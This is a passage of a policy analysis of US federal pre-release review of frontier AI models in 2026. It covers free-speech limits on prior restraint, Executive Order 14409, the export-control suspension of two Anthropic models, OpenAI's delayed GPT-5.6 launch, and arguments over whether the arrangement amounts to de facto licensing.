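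The other objection is that stopping a release is a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The argument is most plausible for open weights, because releasing a file looks more like publishing a book than running a service does.

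The government's best defense of a ban is that it restricts what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) gives this argument some support. A federal appeals court treated software for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the software did. A ban on a model that helps people make weapons would have a similar target, although the model would give that help in words.

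In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court, where the censor has the burden of proof. If judges applied that standard to AI, ARI's 72-hour limit and Anthropic's option of acting only through the courts would be fairly safe from challenge, but the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be much more vulnerable. The bill allows an immediate claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it doesn't clearly allow a claim that a particular order violates free speech. Congress could fix this by letting a developer go to court as soon as it receives a provisional order, while keeping the order in force until a judge rules.

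This objection hardly applies to a requirement only to notify the government, because notification alone restrains nobody. A mandatory 30-day wait is a short restraint, and it would be easier to defend if the law let the developer release the model when the 30 days ended.

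## Federal review of new models in the United States in 2026

Congress has never passed a law requiring developers to submit frontier models for federal review before release. But in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration delayed one company's launch and issued an order that led another company to switch off two models. Both events came within weeks of an executive order in which the administration promised not to create a licensing system, so they are a practical test of the line between notification and licensing.

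### From testing agreements to an executive order

The review grew out of voluntary testing. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government access to models before release, according to the James Madison Institute. They have done this under agreements with NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements didn't provide for publishing test results and left out some frontier developers. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

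By then officials were worried about AI models' hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking, and had given access only to selected organisations. The White House drafted an order on reviewing such models, which President Trump was due to sign on May 21. He dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". On June 2 he signed a scaled-back version.

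### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Americans for Responsible Innovation had recommended in May, in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), that the government select developers rather than models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software and computing power around the model.

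The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model before the public does. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the model is released to those partners. If the government took the full 30 days and the partners then had two weeks, the public would get the model about six weeks after officials did.

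Nothing in the order's section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This clause limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so an official who stopped a model under one of those laws would not be violating the order. A third clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court.

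On paper, the order creates neither a notification requirement nor a licence, because no developer has to file anything or faces a penalty under it for not taking part. The Congressional Research Service calls it a "voluntary notification and review window" and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but treats the classified benchmarks and the review window as significant new institutions.

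### Two models off the market

Ten days after the order, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. The directive did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A company that doesn't know its customers' nationality has few other options. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers to consider whether they now need to check customers' nationality.

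Anthropic disputed the reason. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), an online summary of its statement, the company said the government was worried about one narrow jailbreak, which had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could do the same. It isn't clear who in the government made the decision, or on what evidence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

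De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted nineteen days, which would put its end around July 1. De Mooy, a governance consultant, adds that Anthropic's customers had no warning that the government could shut off a critical supplier and no published process for restoring access.

On June 26, OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the capabilities of its new model, GPT-5.6, before the launch. It said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners and had told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

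### A finished framework that nobody can read

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), and the White House invited industry partners to a meeting the next day. It has refused to publish the text.

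In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). On September 9, more than two dozen groups, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to release the framework.

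The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *The Many Open Questions* in Lawfare (Conner, 2026). He wrote that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models before release.

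### The autumn releases and the task force

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing sources, that by early October the government had used the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and, most recently, Google. The sources didn't name specific models or conditions, so it isn't clear whether officials asked Google to hold anything back, as they had asked OpenAI.

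Meanwhile, the administration was relying more on companies' promises. In September, AI chief executives signed a safety accord that Trump called "morally binding". Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News, but his administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

It also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The charter the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The task force began by commissioning a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

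That week its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", although no federal statute defined what a company must report or by when. The first meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the leaders, will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Curi describes Michael and other officials as wary of regulation that might slow developers down.

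Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. The task force did not include CISA, the cybersecurity agency, although the June order gave it a role in designing the framework. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) cites experts who said the task force could struggle to work with power companies, hospitals and other critical operators without CISA.

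### Notification, licence or something else

The table sorts the federal steps by whether a developer could release its model if the government did not respond, which is the difference between notification and licensing.

| Step | Did the developer legally need consent? | If the government said nothing | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | The developer could release | Voluntary testing |
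| Executive Order 14409 as written | No | The developer could release | Voluntary testing with early notice |
| June 12 directive | Yes, to serve foreign nationals | The ban would continue | Suspension after release |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 8 | No | OpenAI would wait, or risk a confrontation | Licence in practice |
| Autumn reviews | No | Unknown | Unclear |

The June 12 directive was legally binding, but it stopped models that Anthropic had already released, so it was closer to an emergency suspension than a licence. It lacked the protections that the FRONTIER Act would require for such an order, including a fixed end date and a hearing.

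GPT-5.6 is the harder case. OpenAI had the model ready, changed its launch because officials asked, and opened the model to everyone only after they agreed. An applicant in a licensing system would do the same. But OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and companies sometimes do what a government asks because they think the request is reasonable. OpenAI's behaviour fits both de facto licensing and voluntary cooperation, which differ only in what would have happened if it had refused.

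Fear is a plausible part of the explanation, since OpenAI's main rival had lost two models two weeks earlier. The government is also a customer. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum on June 5 told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A developer that refused a review might have worried about its contracts as well as its launch.

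### The argument that this is licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, without explicit authority from Congress. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked as a burden on innovation, required much less.

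People on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence. The second point is probably the most damaging criticism. An ordinary licensing agency has to tell applicants what to prove, and an applicant who proves it can expect approval or go to court if refused. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, so it had no way to show that it had complied.

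Conner's larger fear is that a White House that picks trusted partners in secret could abuse that power. It could give one political party's organisation early access to a model before an election and leave out the other, or hold back a company while letting through a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration has been fighting Anthropic since February over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". That dispute makes it harder to see the June directive purely as a judgement about a jailbreak, although it doesn't show that officials acted out of spite.

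Conner goes beyond the evidence when he writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The framework didn't exist on June 12, and Anthropic had had a testing agreement for about two years. By Anthropic's account, the dispute was over how serious a flaw was, not over a refusal to cooperate. The directive also contradicts the June order less starkly than Conner suggests, because the order left agencies' other powers alone. But his argument doesn't depend on either claim. A developer that has seen the government take a rival's product off the market has reason to wait for permission, whatever the rival did to provoke it.

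### The argument on the other side

The administration's best defence is that the order doesn't invoke any statute that could support compulsory review. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block an attempt to impose review without one. A developer could therefore refuse, but it might not dare to, since winning a lawsuit takes months and the government had shown with Anthropic that it could act in a day under export law.

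The risk was also urgent. Conner accepts that action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. De Mooy calls security review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. Neither objects much to the delays. A twelve-day delay is less than half the standard wait for a merger, although officials had first seen GPT-5.6 some time before June 26.

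The voluntary approach was also fast. The administration took 60 days to go from a signed order to a finished framework, while the Biden administration took about eleven months just to propose its reporting rule for AI developers. A formal rule would almost certainly have arrived after GPT-5.6 was released. Scott Kupor, another of the task force's leaders, told Curi that the worst approach would be to build regulation on "a static set of knowledge". BGR considered the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

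This is a good reason not to write a formal regulation in June, but it doesn't justify keeping a finished framework secret in October, since publishing it takes little time. De Mooy points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. For decades the government published the key length at which encryption software fell under the rules, while keeping its methods for assessing the software classified. For AI models, it could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

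De Mooy would also have the framework set a maximum length for reviews, after which developers could release the model by default. To restrict a model for longer, officials would have to name the law that allowed it and explain why, and developers could appeal to another authority. With those changes, testing would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. Officials would still have their 30 days, and would mainly lose the ability to keep a company waiting without giving a reason.

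The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government does not need the power to compel developers, because CAISI was already testing models well without it. The institute also worries that officials with such power would demand political concessions. Its argument counts against the administration's June actions as much as it supports voluntary review.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

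Gold reported that the White House previewed the framework to selected companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's September letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench their models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) covers the same complaint.

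Start-ups' disadvantage grows as larger developers gain experience with the process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google learn more about which models are covered each time one of theirs is reviewed, while a start-up with a strong hacking model has to guess. Under the order, the start-up can ask the government whether its model is covered, and officials may share their assessment, which helps if it knows whom to contact. But it can't plan its launch around the answer until it receives one, and it can't check that answer against any public standard.

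An order like the June directive would be harder for open-weight developers to comply with, because they can't switch off a model that people have already downloaded, and they can't tell which downloaders are foreign nationals. If a developer thinks there is even a modest chance of such an order, its safest choice is not to publish the weights. Even a strict written threshold would help, because developers well below it could release their weights without worrying.

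Many small developers may be far below the secret threshold, since Mythos-level hacking ability was rare when the administration wrote the order. The letter and the news reports describe companies being shut out of meetings but include no cases of officials blocking a release. The harm so far may therefore be mostly uncertainty, though only the government knows who is affected.

The same secrecy applies to early access for companies. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations were on the approved list in early August, with no published criteria for joining it. A small security firm that isn't on the list gets each powerful new model later than competitors that are, and its customers may wait longer for software fixes.

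### Have the reviews prevented anything?

Government testers found jailbreaks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards under the earlier agreements, but there is much less evidence about the 2026 reviews. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. ABC News reports that the White House has also asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that CAISI could then alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others think the centre could gain influence and money.

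The pause doesn't seem to have covered every model. The official page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were switched off. A review that depends on American developers' cooperation can't delay a Chinese release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

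The Anthropic shutdown is the most likely example of a prevented harm, but whether it helped depends on a disputed fact. If the jailbreak revealed only vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, as Anthropic says, then blocking it for nineteen days protected almost nobody. If it let attackers do something new, the shutdown may have been worth the disruption to customers. Outsiders can't tell which is true without the government's evidence.

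The early release of GPT-5.6 would be easier to evaluate. Defenders get a model first so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it, and the obvious measure is how many serious flaws the early partners fixed in those twelve days. The June order told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs, and the clearinghouse could collect this number. De Mooy suggests publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Officials could release these figures without giving attackers useful information.
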